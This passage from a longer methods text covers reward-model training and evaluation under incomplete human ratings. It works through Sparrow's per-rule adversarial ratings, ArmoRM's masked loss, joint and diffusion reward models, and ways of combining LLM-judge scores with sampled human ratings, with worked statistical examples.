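This is the Bradley–Terry model. It has the same form as the Rasch model in PISA, with the second answer's score in place of the question's difficulty, so an answer that scores one unit higher again has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. Other reward models learn from attribute ratings, usually by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

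Missing ratings are easier to handle in reward models than in PISA's population model, where the gaps were in the predictors. A reward model predicts from text, which is always complete, so a missing rating just means one fewer training example, although the reason it is missing still matters.

### One rule per dialogue in Sparrow

Sparrow was a research chatbot built by the AI lab DeepMind and described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). The researchers divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. In one of the two main rating tasks, each rater saw a single rule and tried to make the chatbot break it in conversation. The rater then judged whether it had, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded "unsure"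 answers and reduced the others to yes or no.

The table shows eight of the 23 rules.

| Rule | Ratings | Share broken |
|---|---|---|
| Do not claim feelings or opinions | 4,302 | 41% |
| Do not pretend to have a body | 2,571 | 30% |
| Do not offer medical advice | 1,168 | 19% |
| Do not give specific legal advice | 1,022 | 8% |
| Do not make harmful statements (general rule) | 955 | 22% |
| Do not insult anyone | 562 | 14% |
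| Do not make threats | 517 | 9% |
| Do not be sexually aggressive | 284 | 13% |

The researchers collected 14,576 of these adversarial dialogues and 27,522 ratings across all 23 rules. Rating every dialogue on every rule would have taken 335,248 ratings, so they collected at most about 8% of the possible ratings. The data contained only about 37 violations for sexual aggression, compared with about 1,760 for claims of feelings or opinions.

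Glaese and colleagues trained one model on all these ratings. The model takes a dialogue and the text of a rule as input and predicts whether Sparrow followed the rule. Because all the rules share the same parameters, ratings about insults can improve predictions about threats. A rule-conditional model would also accept a new rule that nobody has rated, but its predictions would then depend entirely on what it had learned from the other rules. Rubric-based LLM judges now similarly take the wording of a criterion as input.

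The rule comes after the dialogue in the model's input, so the software can process the dialogue once and reuse the result for every rule.

The rule model predicted a rating for every answer on every rule, in effect imputing the whole table from the text. To train Sparrow, the researchers averaged each answer's predicted ratings and added the result to a score for how much people would like the answer.

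### One general question or many specific ones

Raters also judged LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot, on individual rules, but according to Glaese and colleagues its developers did not use the separate labels to reduce or measure violations. To find out whether specific rules are worth using, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 dialogues with a chatbot that had instructions but no training on the rules. In 538 dialogues, raters tried to make it break a specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break the general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples.

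Other raters then judged the dialogues on all the rules, with two independent ratings per rule. To avoid fatigue, each rater judged at most five rules per dialogue. Of Sparrow's data, these ratings come closest to a planned missing data design, because each rater filled in a small part of the table and together they completed it. The method was expensive because rating 23 rules twice, at five rules per rater, takes ten raters, who all have to read the dialogue. The researchers used it only for this comparison.

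Raters who targeted a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it than raters who targeted harm in general. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people apparently did not think of as harmful, even though it was on their list. But the general rule was also useful, because at least 19 of the dialogues that targeted it contained harms that no specific rule covered. A developer who splits harmlessness into narrow attributes should therefore keep a general question.

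Raters agreed more about specific rules than about the general rule. When the researchers merged the specific ratings into a single verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any rule, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.37 for the general rule. The 95% intervals (0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46) do not quite overlap. Nobody judged more than five rules, so the merged verdicts combine ratings from several people, which may also have affected agreement.

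The researchers also compared a rule-conditional model with a classifier that only predicted whether a dialogue broke any rule. They trained both on 70% of the 538 dialogues and tested them on the rest. They measured the chance that each model gave a higher risk score to a random dialogue with a violation than to a random one without.

| Training data | Rule-conditional model | General classifier |
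|---|---|---|
| About 190 dialogues | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| About 380 dialogues | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The rule-conditional model did better with half the dialogues than the general classifier did with all of them. Part of the advantage may come from the models' designs. The rule-conditional model generated a text answer to a question, which draws on the language model's pretraining, while the general classifier had a new output layer trained from scratch.

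### Why Sparrow's gaps are not random

In each of Sparrow's adversarial dialogues, a participant tried to get the model to break a particular rule and then judged whether it had, so a rule's ratings come mostly from deliberate attempts to elicit violations.

This makes the raw violation rates useless as estimates for all the dialogues. In dialogues aimed at the rule on financial advice, people rated the chatbot as breaking it 16% of the time. If the chatbot broke that rule in 1% of dialogues aimed at other rules, and each of the 23 rules was the target equally often, the rate across all dialogues would be 1.7%. Recording the target rule would not be enough to estimate this rate, because the analyst would still need ratings on financial advice from dialogues aimed at other rules.

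Targeting does less harm to the rule model than to the averages, because the model takes the dialogue as input and the target affects the rating mainly through what the dialogue contains. Targeting also provides far more violations to learn from. With the rates above, 1,000 randomly chosen dialogues would contain about 17 violations of the rule on financial advice, compared with 160 in 1,000 targeted ones. But the model has few ordinary dialogues from which to learn when financial talk is harmless, a judgement it has to make constantly when scoring answers.

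Raters could also skip rules and tasks to protect their well-being. In the adversarial task, they could skip a rule before the conversation began, so skipping affected only who judged that rule. When rating existing dialogues, they read the dialogue before deciding whether to skip it. Two raters reported skipping a dialogue about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. If raters tend to skip the worst dialogues, the ratings are missing not at random.

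The researchers limited how many examples of sensitive rules they collected and how often each rater saw them, and raised the limits only if raters reported no ill effects. Collecting fewer examples makes estimates less precise but doesn't by itself bias them. However, the researchers also targeted the more harmful rules later, on newer versions of the chatbot, so if threats are rarer than claims of having feelings, the change in the chatbot could be part of the reason.

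Training on the rules did not make Sparrow more resistant to attacks on five of them: stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they had too little data for these rules, and that Sparrow, which could search the web, often found convincing sources for bad advice. Too little data can't be the whole explanation, because medical and legal advice each had over 1,000 ratings, and sexual aggression, which had the fewest, is not among the five.

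### ArmoRM and the masked loss

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained ArmoRM to predict 19 attributes using eight existing datasets. Merging these datasets left gaps in the training ratings.

| Dataset | Examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
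| Prometheus | 200,000 | One overall score |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Five attributes of programming answers |
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safety |
| Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| OpenOrca | 13,000 | One overall score |
| Math-Preference | 2,400 | Instruction following, shared with UltraFeedback |

The merged table has 585,400 rows and 19 columns, or 11.1 million cells. About 1.9 million of the cells contain a rating, and the other 83% are empty. Much of the data did not come from people. For example, GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, while about 200 people in the US rated HelpSteer.

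Wang, Xiong and colleagues put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and ignored the missing ones during training. This is called a masked loss. Let o = 1 if answer i has a rating on attribute k, and o = 0 if it doesn't. The training minimises

L = Σ o_ik (predicted_ik − actual_ik)²

Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for accuracy, 0.4 for clarity and 0.9 for politeness. The actual ratings are 0.5 for accuracy and 1.0 for politeness, and nobody rated clarity. The loss is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, and clarity contributes nothing. Treating the missing rating as a zero would add 0.16 to the loss and push the clarity prediction down without any rating to justify it.

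### Nineteen separate regressions

ArmoRM's developers started with an existing reward model, which several of them had helped to train on comparisons. They froze it, which means that the new training did not change it, and used it to turn each answer into a list of numbers called features. Each attribute then got its own set of weights:

predicted rating of answer i on attribute k = w_k · f_i

where f_i are the answer's features and w_k the attribute's weights. To find the best weights, we set the derivative of the loss to zero:

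Σ o_ik (w_k · f_i − actual_ik) f_i = 0

The sum runs over the answers, and the equation contains only the ratings and weights for attribute k. Training with a masked loss is therefore the same as fitting 19 separate regressions, each to the rows that have a rating for its attribute. HelpSteer's 35,000 coherence ratings determine the coherence weights, and the other 550,400 examples don't affect them. In Sparrow's rule model, by contrast, every rating changes parameters that all the rules use.

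The attributes in ArmoRM do share the features, but these came from the earlier training on comparisons and not from the attribute ratings.

ArmoRM combines the 19 predictions into one score using weights that depend on the prompt, so that safety can matter more for a dangerous request than for a maths problem. A small network learned these weights from about a million comparisons. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its features. Because ArmoRM's training included so many additional comparisons, the improvement does not show how much the attribute ratings contributed.

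### When each attribute has its own dataset

The 19 attributes make 171 pairs. Only 30 pairs have both attributes from the same dataset. The other 141 have a joint coverage of zero unless some answers appear in several datasets.

This affected how ArmoRM's developers corrected for verbosity. Most attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, so they subtracted some of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the amount that made the correlation zero on UltraFeedback's answers. But verbosity ratings exist only in HelpSteer, so for an attribute like honesty they had to remove the correlation between two predictions, which can differ a lot from the correlation between ratings. Suppose the text predicts half the variance of honesty ratings and half that of verbosity ratings, and the two predictions correlate at 0.8. The ratings would then correlate at 0.4 if their unpredicted parts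 are unrelated, but otherwise the correlation could be anything from −0.1 to 0.9. The correction is still reasonable for ranking answers, since the score uses only predictions, but it doesn't show how honesty and verbosity are related in people's judgements.

Differences between attribute scores also reflect differences between datasets. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer both include helpfulness ratings, but they used different raters, instructions and answers. ArmoRM's developers sensibly treated the two as separate attributes. If ArmoRM predicts 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other, the raters, instructions or answers could explain the gap.

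The model also has to extrapolate when an attribute was rated in only one dataset. It learned code readability only from programming answers, but it predicts this attribute for poems too. Safety ratings come only from BeaverTails, which deliberately includes offensive content. The network that sets the weights can learn to ignore an irrelevant attribute, but there are no ratings to check the model's predictions of these attributes outside the dataset where they were rated.

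If the same people rated a total of 1,000 answers from all eight datasets on all 19 attributes, every pair of attributes that applies to the same kind of answer would have some joint ratings. That would take at most 19,000 ratings, about 1% of the number ArmoRM used.

### Masking or imputing

A masked loss gives correct predictions if, among answers with the same text, whether a rating is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. The model must also be flexible enough to fit both rated and unrated answers. Choosing at random which ratings to collect guarantees the first condition. Targeting, as in Sparrow, can also meet it if the target affects ratings only through the text.

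The condition fails if the gaps depend on another rating. Take the earlier form that asks about harmlessness 80% of the time after a low accuracy score and 20% of the time otherwise. Suppose that half of the raters give a certain kind of answer a low accuracy score, and that those raters give it 3 for harmlessness on average, while the others give it 4. The correct prediction is 3.5. But the observed ratings contain four times as many from the first half, so a masked loss leads to

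(0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 3.2

The developer can correct this by imputing harmlessness from both the text and the accuracy score. Alternatively, the developer can keep the masked loss and divide each rating's contribution by its probability of being collected, which is known because the form's rules set it. Neither method works without further assumptions if a rating's chance of being missing depends on its own unseen value.

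Imputation can also make predictions more precise, but only if it uses information that the text does not provide. Filling the gaps with the model's own predictions gives the same result as a mask, because those cells add zero to the loss. The same rater's scores on other attributes are more useful. The gain in precision from using them follows the variance formula for the three-form design, with R² now meaning the share of the leftover variation (what the text does not predict) that the other scores predict. Much of the leftover variation probably comes from the rater's mood or severity, so the gain partly compensates for noise that affects all the rater's scores.

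Filling gaps with best guesses does less damage when training minimises squared error than it did in Enders's simulation of correlations. The model learns the average rating for each text, and random draws around the best guess would not change that average. Developers still should not count the guesses as ratings when judging the model's reliability.

A joint model of the attributes can also estimate the probability that a response has several of them at once, which separate outputs don't determine. If a response has a 90% chance of being accurate and a 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that it is both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Estimating where it falls in that range requires ratings of both attributes on the same responses.

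Imputation would have added little to ArmoRM's data, so masking was the sensible choice. Nearly every example has ratings for all of its own dataset's attributes and none of the others, so the data contain no information on how the leftover variation in one dataset's attributes relates to that in another's. The three-form design does provide this information, but a developer who uses only a masked loss with separate outputs discards it.

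### Shared parameters

Training on one attribute can also improve predictions of another if it changes the features they share. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a language model with one output for overall preference and others for the attributes. The training data included comparisons without attribute ratings and answers with attribute ratings. Each example contributed only to the part of the loss for its type of data, as with a mask, but both parts changed the same underlying model.

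The table compares the attribute outputs after training on attribute ratings alone with those after joint training. RM-Bench, like RewardBench, tests whether a model picks the better answer.

| Base model and data | RewardBench, alone | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, alone | RM-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
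| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

The preference output's RewardBench score also rose with Gemma, from 68.2 to 72.8 with the larger datasets and from 64.2 to 71.0 with the smaller ones. A larger model trained on 20,000 attribute-rated answers and 80,000 comparisons matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 on the four main parts of RewardBench, although ArmoRM was trained on about 16 times as much data. The two models started from different base models, so the method may not be the only reason the larger model matched ArmoRM with less data.

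These benchmarks measure preference, and the researchers averaged the attribute outputs to get a single score. The gains therefore show that the average predicts preference better, but not that the coherence output measures coherence better. Joint training could even make the outputs more alike. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. They see this as an advantage, but for a developer who wants to know an answer's separate strengths and weaknesses, it could amount to a halo effect in the model. Comparing each output with people's ratings of that attribute on new answers would test this.

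Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, reused ArmoRM's merged data and frozen features but replaced the separate regressions with a small network shared by all 19 attributes. The network starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a set of 19 plausible ratings for the answer. Different noise produces a different set. To score an answer, the researchers drew 32 sets and averaged all the ratings.

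Training again uses a masked loss. The software fills the empty cells with zeros, gives the network a list of which ratings are real, and computes the loss only on those. When scoring new answers, the researchers marked all 19 attributes as real, a pattern that presumably never occurred in training. The model scored 65.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the test, with this pattern and 65.1 with patterns from the training data. The difference is no larger than chance variation, since the score had a standard deviation of 0.5 over ten runs with different random noise.

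| Benchmark | ArmoRM | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| PPE, human preference | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| PPE, correctness | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 78.0 |
| RM-Bench | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| JudgeBench | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| Average | 62.3 | 66.2 |

More than half of the improvement in the average comes from RMB. The original reward model that supplied the features averaged 64.3, also higher than ArmoRM. Wang, He and colleagues attribute the gain over ArmoRM to the new network because the data and features were the same. But ArmoRM weights its attributes according to the prompt, while the diffusion model takes a plain average, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing parameters.

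The researchers also trained the network on 240,000 UltraFeedback examples with five attributes, which gave a RewardBench 2 score of 54.6, and on 284,000 examples from the merged data with all 19 attributes, which gave 63.9. Merging incomplete datasets therefore seems worthwhile, although the wider variety of prompts and raters may have helped more than the additional attributes. A version trained on 273,000 comparisons and no attribute ratings averaged 65.8 on the six benchmarks, slightly more than the 65.1 averaged by the version trained on the 284,000 attribute-rated examples. If a developer only needs to rank answers, attribute ratings may not be worth collecting.

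The random sets of ratings resemble the draws in multiple imputation, and they partly reflect how much people disagree. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, they matched the actual raters' distribution more closely than a single distribution for all answers did, by all three measures used. On correctness, they matched it more closely by only one measure. All the draws come from one trained network, so they leave out the uncertainty about its parameters, which multiple imputation should include. The merged data rarely contain ratings from two datasets for the same answer, so correlations in the draws between attributes from different datasets mostly reflect how the network generalises.

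### Do feedback pipelines use planned designs?

None of these systems began with a planned missing data design. Sparrow's gaps came mainly from targeting individual rules, and the others' came from combining datasets. No published pipeline for human feedback seems to be described as using planned missing data, or to choose attributes at random so that every pair of attributes is rated together often enough. Some developers may do this under another name or without publishing it.

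A masked loss or a rule-conditional model can be trained on any pattern of missing ratings, so a developer only has to choose the additional rules at random and record the selection probabilities. In a task like Sparrow's, each rater could judge the target rule first and then two others, drawn at random from the remaining 22. If each rule were the target equally often, 14,576 dialogues would give every rule about 1,270 ratings from dialogues that targeted a different rule, enough to estimate a violation rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point. Every pair of rules would be rated together on about 170 dialogues. At 15 seconds per rating, the additional ratings would take about 120 hours, with no extra reading, because the rater has just held the conversation.

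## Automated ratings for every item, human ratings for some

ArmoRM was trained on a mix of human and GPT-4 ratings, both treated the same way. A developer can instead have an LLM judge rate every item and people rate a random sample, then use the human ratings to correct the judge's.

Graham and colleagues described this kind of design, which they called two-method measurement, alongside the three-form design. Everyone in a study gets a cheap, less valid measure, and a few people also get an expensive, more valid one. In their simulations, this gave smaller standard errors than spending the same money on a smaller study in which everyone got both measures. The advantage was largest when the measures differed a lot in cost and the effects were small.

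Rhemtulla and Hancock illustrate the design with a study of whether attentive first-graders become better readers. Teachers report on the attentiveness of 500 pupils, and observers also watch 125 of them in class. The observations let the analyst separate attentiveness from the teachers' bias, and the other 375 pupils add precision. The design works only if both measures reflect the same quality. If the cheaper measure, here the teachers' reports, is noisy but unbiased, using it alone with more people is usually more efficient.

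### A reading programme with two sets of tests

In *Planned missing data in early literacy interventions*, Rippe and Merkelbach (2021) added better tests to a large Dutch experiment. Kindergartners, mostly with weak early literacy, used either a computer programme about letters or digital picture books. In a small earlier study, children born slightly early or small had benefited especially from the letter programme, but in the large experiment the effect was weaker and appeared only in those born early.

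Poor measurement could have been the reason. The teachers who gave the tests knew which programme each child had used and spent about ten minutes per child. Research assistants who did not know the programme gave three more tests to about a third of the 439 children with complete data, chosen at random.

| Tests in the model | Extra benefit for children born early | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
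| Teachers' tests only | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.154 |
| With a combined score from the assistants' tests | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.053 |
| With the assistants' writing test only | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.019 |

Rippe and Merkelbach conclude that the writing test made the model more efficient. Their figures don't support this. The standard error rose slightly, and the standard error for the programme's overall effect more than doubled, from 0.05 to 0.12. The result became significant because the estimate doubled. They also tried five ways of combining the extra tests and preferred the one that fitted best, so the p-value of 0.019 probably overstates the evidence.

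Their practical advice is still sensible. An expensive measure is only useful if it measures what the researcher wants to know, and one of the extra tests measured vocabulary, which the letter programme does not teach. The model with a separate vocabulary score also did not fit well.

### The corrected mean

In human feedback, the LLM judge takes the teachers' place. Suppose a chatbot wrote 2,000 answers, and the judge's clarity ratings for them average 4.1. People rate 200 of the answers, chosen at random. On those 200, the human ratings average 3.6 and the judge's average 4.0. The corrected mean is the judge's average over all answers plus the average human-minus-judge difference on the rated ones:

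4.1 + (3.6 − 4.0) = 3.7

The estimate is unbiased because, over many random samples, the judge's average on the human-rated answers equals its average on all answers. The two averages cancel, leaving the average human rating. In the example, the corrected mean is 0.1 above the plain human average because the judge's ratings suggest that the 200 human-rated answers were slightly worse than the rest.

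Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, show that it can be worse than ignoring the judge. Let H be the human rating, J the judge's rating and n the number of human ratings. If the judge has rated very many answers, the variance of the corrected mean is

Var(H − J)/n = [Var(H) + Var(J) − 2Cov(H, J)]/n

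If both ratings have a variance of 1, this variance is smaller than that of the plain human average only when the human and automated ratings correlate above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, it is 40% larger.

The remedy is to multiply the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on rated answers)

The best λ is the slope from a regression of the human ratings on the judge's, normally kept between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.6, the example gives 3.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 3.66. A useless judge gets a weight of zero, which leaves the plain human average. (The analyst has to estimate λ, so with very few human ratings a weak judge can still do slight harm.)

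Unlike the two-method model, the corrected mean does not require the judge and the people to measure the same quality. It always estimates the average human rating, and a judge that measures something else just correlates less with the human ratings.

### Unequal chances of human review

Developers often want people to check some answers more than others, such as those the judge considers harmful. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends the doubly robust estimator for this:

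estimate = average over all answers of [m + (o/π)(H − m)]

Here m is the human rating predicted from the judge's rating and anything else known about the answer, π is the chance that the answer goes to a person, and o is 1 if a person rated it and 0 if not.

Suppose a person would rate an answer 5, the automated prediction is 2, and the answer has a one-in-four chance of human review. If no human reviews it, it contributes 2 to the average. If one does, it contributes 2 + (5 − 2)/0.25 = 14. The expected contribution is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 14 = 5, the same as the human rating. Any other prediction would also give an expected contribution of 5, because o/π averages 1. A prediction of 4.8 would make the estimate less noisy, because the two possible contributions, 4.8 and 5.6, are much closer together.

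The estimator is called "doubly" robust because it needs only the predictions or the selection probabilities to be right, not both. The analyst has to guess both in ordinary missing data problems, but in a planned design the developer sets the probabilities, so a poor automated judge makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. This protection disappears if raters skip some of the answers they get or if someone picks the answers by hand.

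In a simple case, the judge flags 500 of 10,000 answers as harmful. People check a random half of the flagged answers and a random twentieth of the others. They find 150 harmful answers among the 250 flagged ones they check and 5 among the 475 others. Each harmful answer they find counts for 1/π answers, which is 2 if it was flagged and 20 if it wasn't. The estimate is therefore 150 × 2 + 5 × 20 = 400 harmful answers, or 4% of all answers, while the raw share among the checked answers is 21%. The standard error is about 0.45 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the unflagged answers, because each harmful one found adds 20 to the total.

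### How many human ratings are enough

Kim starts from the number of human ratings that would be enough without a judge, n*, and asks how many a developer needs if the judge has rated N answers. Let R² be the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If every answer has the same chance of human review, the required number n satisfies

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

which is the variance formula for the three-form design, with the judge's ratings in the role of X. Solving for n gives

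n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R²n*/N)

The table applies this to a developer who would need 200 human ratings without a judge.

| Judge–human correlation | R² | Human ratings, 400 answers judged | Human ratings, 2,000 answers judged | Minimum, however many judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 191 | 184 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 172 | 154 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 136 | 108 | 102 |
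| 0.8 | 0.64 | 106 | 77 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 64 | 42 | 38 |

If the judge's ratings correlate with human ratings at 0.5, they save less than a quarter of the human ratings, even with 2,000 judged answers. Kim's main example assumes an R² of 0.70, which requires a correlation of 0.84. In that example, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judged answers give an estimate as precise as 200 human ratings alone. Having the judge rate more answers soon stops helping, because the number of human ratings needed can't fall below n*(1 − R²), where n* is the number needed without the judge.

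Noise in the human ratings also limits R², since no judge can predict the noise. If HelpSteer2's agreement figures (0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for helpfulness) are the shares of variance not due to noise, even a perfect judge would have an R² of only 0.43 for coherence. The developer would then need 120 human ratings for coherence and 46 for helpfulness.

Kim calculates these sample sizes from the formula and does not test them on real ratings, so their accuracy depends on the R² used, which a pilot may not measure well. With 50 pilot ratings and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.67 to 0.88, and the required number of human ratings could be from about 50 to 115. If a developer plans for an R² of 0.70 and collects 65 human ratings, but the true value is 0.40, the estimate will be only as precise as one from 106 human ratings alone, instead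 of the planned 200. Kim therefore suggests planning with a cautiously low R².

Kim also considers a judge that rates some types of answer better than others. With 500 answers each of two types and R² of 0.8 and 0.3, the best plan takes 94 human ratings, 33 of the first type and 61 of the second. Giving every answer an equal chance of review would take about 102 by the same formula. That is a more natural comparison than the 195-rating plan Kim uses, which sends most of the human ratings to the type the judge rates well. In Kim's comparisons with equal chances, the savings reached 12.9% when R² was 0.8 and 0.1, but were barely over 2% when it was 0.6 and 0.3.

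### Which attributes need people most

A developer usually wants a separate average for each attribute and has to divide the human ratings among them. More human ratings are useful for attributes where the automated judge's errors vary from answer to answer, which aren't necessarily those where its average error is largest. If the judge rates every answer exactly one point too high on politeness, for example, a single human rating is enough to measure the error.

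Ye and Yoganarasimhan call the variance that remains after the best correction the rectification difficulty, A. When the best λ lies between 0 and 1, A = Var(H)(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between human and judge. To minimise the sum of the squared errors, the number of human ratings for each attribute should be proportional to

√(wA/c)

where w is the attribute's importance and c the cost of one rating. The table divides 600 human ratings among three equally important attributes with equal costs.

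| | Judge's average error | Standard deviation of remaining errors (√A) | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 1.0 too high | 0.3 | 100 |
| Clarity | 0.2 too high | 0.6 | 200 |
| Accuracy | none | 0.9 | 300 |

The sum of the three variances is 0.0054, compared with 0.0063 if each attribute got 200 ratings. Accuracy still has the largest standard error. A developer who wants the same precision for every attribute can instead make the numbers of ratings proportional to A, which gives 43, 171 and 386.

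Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the rule on two surveys. In one, GPT-4o predicted each person's answers to 68 questions about judgement and decision-making. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted each person's answers to 133 political questions. To avoid a pilot, they trained a model on some questions to predict the difficulty of others from their wording. They measured the reduction in mean squared error compared with plain human averages and equal numbers of answers per question.

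| | Decision survey | Political survey |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only, equal numbers | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Correction and predicted difficulty | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Correction and true difficulty | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| Questions where the best λ was zero | 26 of 68 | 40 of 133 |

Most of the gain came from collecting more human answers on some questions and fewer on others, and much of it may not have required a language model. In the decision survey, the correction reduced the variance by only 4.1% on average, so the questions must differ in difficulty mainly because people's own answers vary more on some than on others. However, Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that their method beats an allocation based on human variance alone.

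The decision survey also shows why a judge's accuracy is a poor guide. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number on people's estimates) was the fourth highest among the 14 topics. But it hardly predicted which people would give which answer, and the best λ was 0.01.

With a small budget, a pilot can increase the final error. Ye and Yoganarasimhan simulated this by drawing 2,000 human answers, about 29 per question, from the decision survey's data. Using 10 answers per question to estimate difficulty made the final error 4.6% larger than with equal numbers of answers per question, because the difficulty estimates were so noisy. Using 20 per question reduced the error by 8.7%.

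The square-root rule assumes that a developer can collect each rating separately, but a rater who has already read an answer needs little extra time to rate another attribute. In the table's example, the developer could collect the 600 ratings on 300 answers, with accuracy on every form, clarity on two thirds and politeness on one third. At three minutes of reading per answer and 15 seconds per rating, this takes 17.5 hours. Asking for all three attributes on every form takes 18.75 hours, which is 7% more, but reduces the summed variance by 22%. Allocating whole blocks of questions makes more sense, especially blocks that require separate work such as checking facts. Ye and Yoganarasimhan extend their rule to blocks by using the total difficulty of the questions in each. Difficulty was also easier to predict for blocks than for single questions.

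### Full ratings or quick comparisons

People can also give less than a full rating. In *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), two language models each propose a score for a text. A person can either score the text, which is expensive, or just say which proposed score is closer to the truth. The developer has to divide a budget between these two kinds of feedback. Choosing between proposed scores is different from the comparisons used to train reward models, where people choose between two answers.

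Dong and colleagues prove that some full scores are necessary. If the models' scores are 3 and 4 and a person prefers the 4, the true score could be 4 or 5, and more comparisons do not determine which. As the share of full scores approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit.

Comparisons are worth buying if they are cheap enough for the information they add. Suppose the models' scores predict 40% of the relevant variation, and adding a comparison raises this to 50%. The comparison adds 10 percentage points, while a full score would add the remaining 60. The developer should then buy some comparisons if a full score costs more than six times as much as a comparison. This assumes that the developer selects texts at random and has a good prediction model.

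One test of the method estimated how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". It used 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness, with proposed scores from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. Mixing the two kinds of judgement gave shorter confidence intervals than buying only full scores, and the intervals still contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended. Using the requests' features to choose which ones to score shortened the intervals further.

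The test probably overstates how well the method works. Dong and colleagues derived the comparisons from the human scores, so the comparisons added no errors of their own, and they assumed that a full score costs 20 to 200 times as much as a comparison. For chatbot answers, if a rater spends three minutes reading either way, then 15 seconds on a rating or 5 seconds on a comparison, a full rating costs only 1.05 times as much. Comparisons could be worthwhile for factual accuracy if a full rating takes half an hour of checking and an expert can compare two proposed scores in three minutes.

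### Weak judges, new systems and single answers

Automated judges may be weakest on the attributes where developers most need human ratings. Kim cites research on 21 aspects of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. If these figures were correlations, a developer who needed 200 human ratings without a judge would, with a judge's ratings of 2,000 answers, need 195 for the aspect with the lowest agreement and 57 for the one with the highest. In the political survey, Gemini assigned nearly every respondent the same presidential vote, and the best weight for its answers was zero on that question, on 7 of 9 questions about Gaza and on 5 of 8 about Ukraine.

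A correction measured on one chatbot may also be wrong for the next. Suppose the judge overrates an old chatbot by 0.2 points and a new one by 0.5, perhaps because the new one sounds more confident. If the developer reuses the old correction, the new chatbot looks 0.3 points better than it is, no matter how many answers the judge rates. Replacing the judge causes the same problem, because some language models rate more harshly than others.

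*Two-Method Planned Missing Designs for Longitudinal Research* (Garnier-Villarreal, Rhemtulla and Little, 2014) simulated a similar situation, in which a cheap measure was used on four occasions and its bias stayed constant, grew or fluctuated. Rhemtulla and Hancock report that using the expensive measure only on the first occasion was enough as long as the bias stayed about the same. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that rectification difficulty was very stable between waves of the decision survey (a correlation of 0.99), but each wave used the same people and the same language model.

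A developer should therefore have people rate a new random sample whenever the chatbot or the judge changes. A small sample can be enough to detect a large shift. If human-minus-judge differences have a standard deviation of 0.7 and the developer knows the old average difference well, 43 human ratings give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 in that average.

Correcting each attribute's average does not correct the associations between attributes. An LLM judge with a strong halo effect will make accuracy and clarity look too closely related, even if both averages are right. The developer can correct the association in a similar way, but only with human ratings of both attributes on the same answers, so the human sample needs joint coverage too.

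The correction also doesn't fix the judge's ratings of single answers. In the example with three attributes, the corrected average for accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, but the corrected score of a single answer typically differs by 0.9 from the rating a person would give. Some of that difference is noise in the person's rating. More human ratings would make the average more precise, but would reduce the errors on single answers only if they led to a better judge or prediction model. A developer who must find and remove individual harmful answers therefore can't rely on a judge just because its corrected averages are precise.

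## A worked design for fourteen attributes

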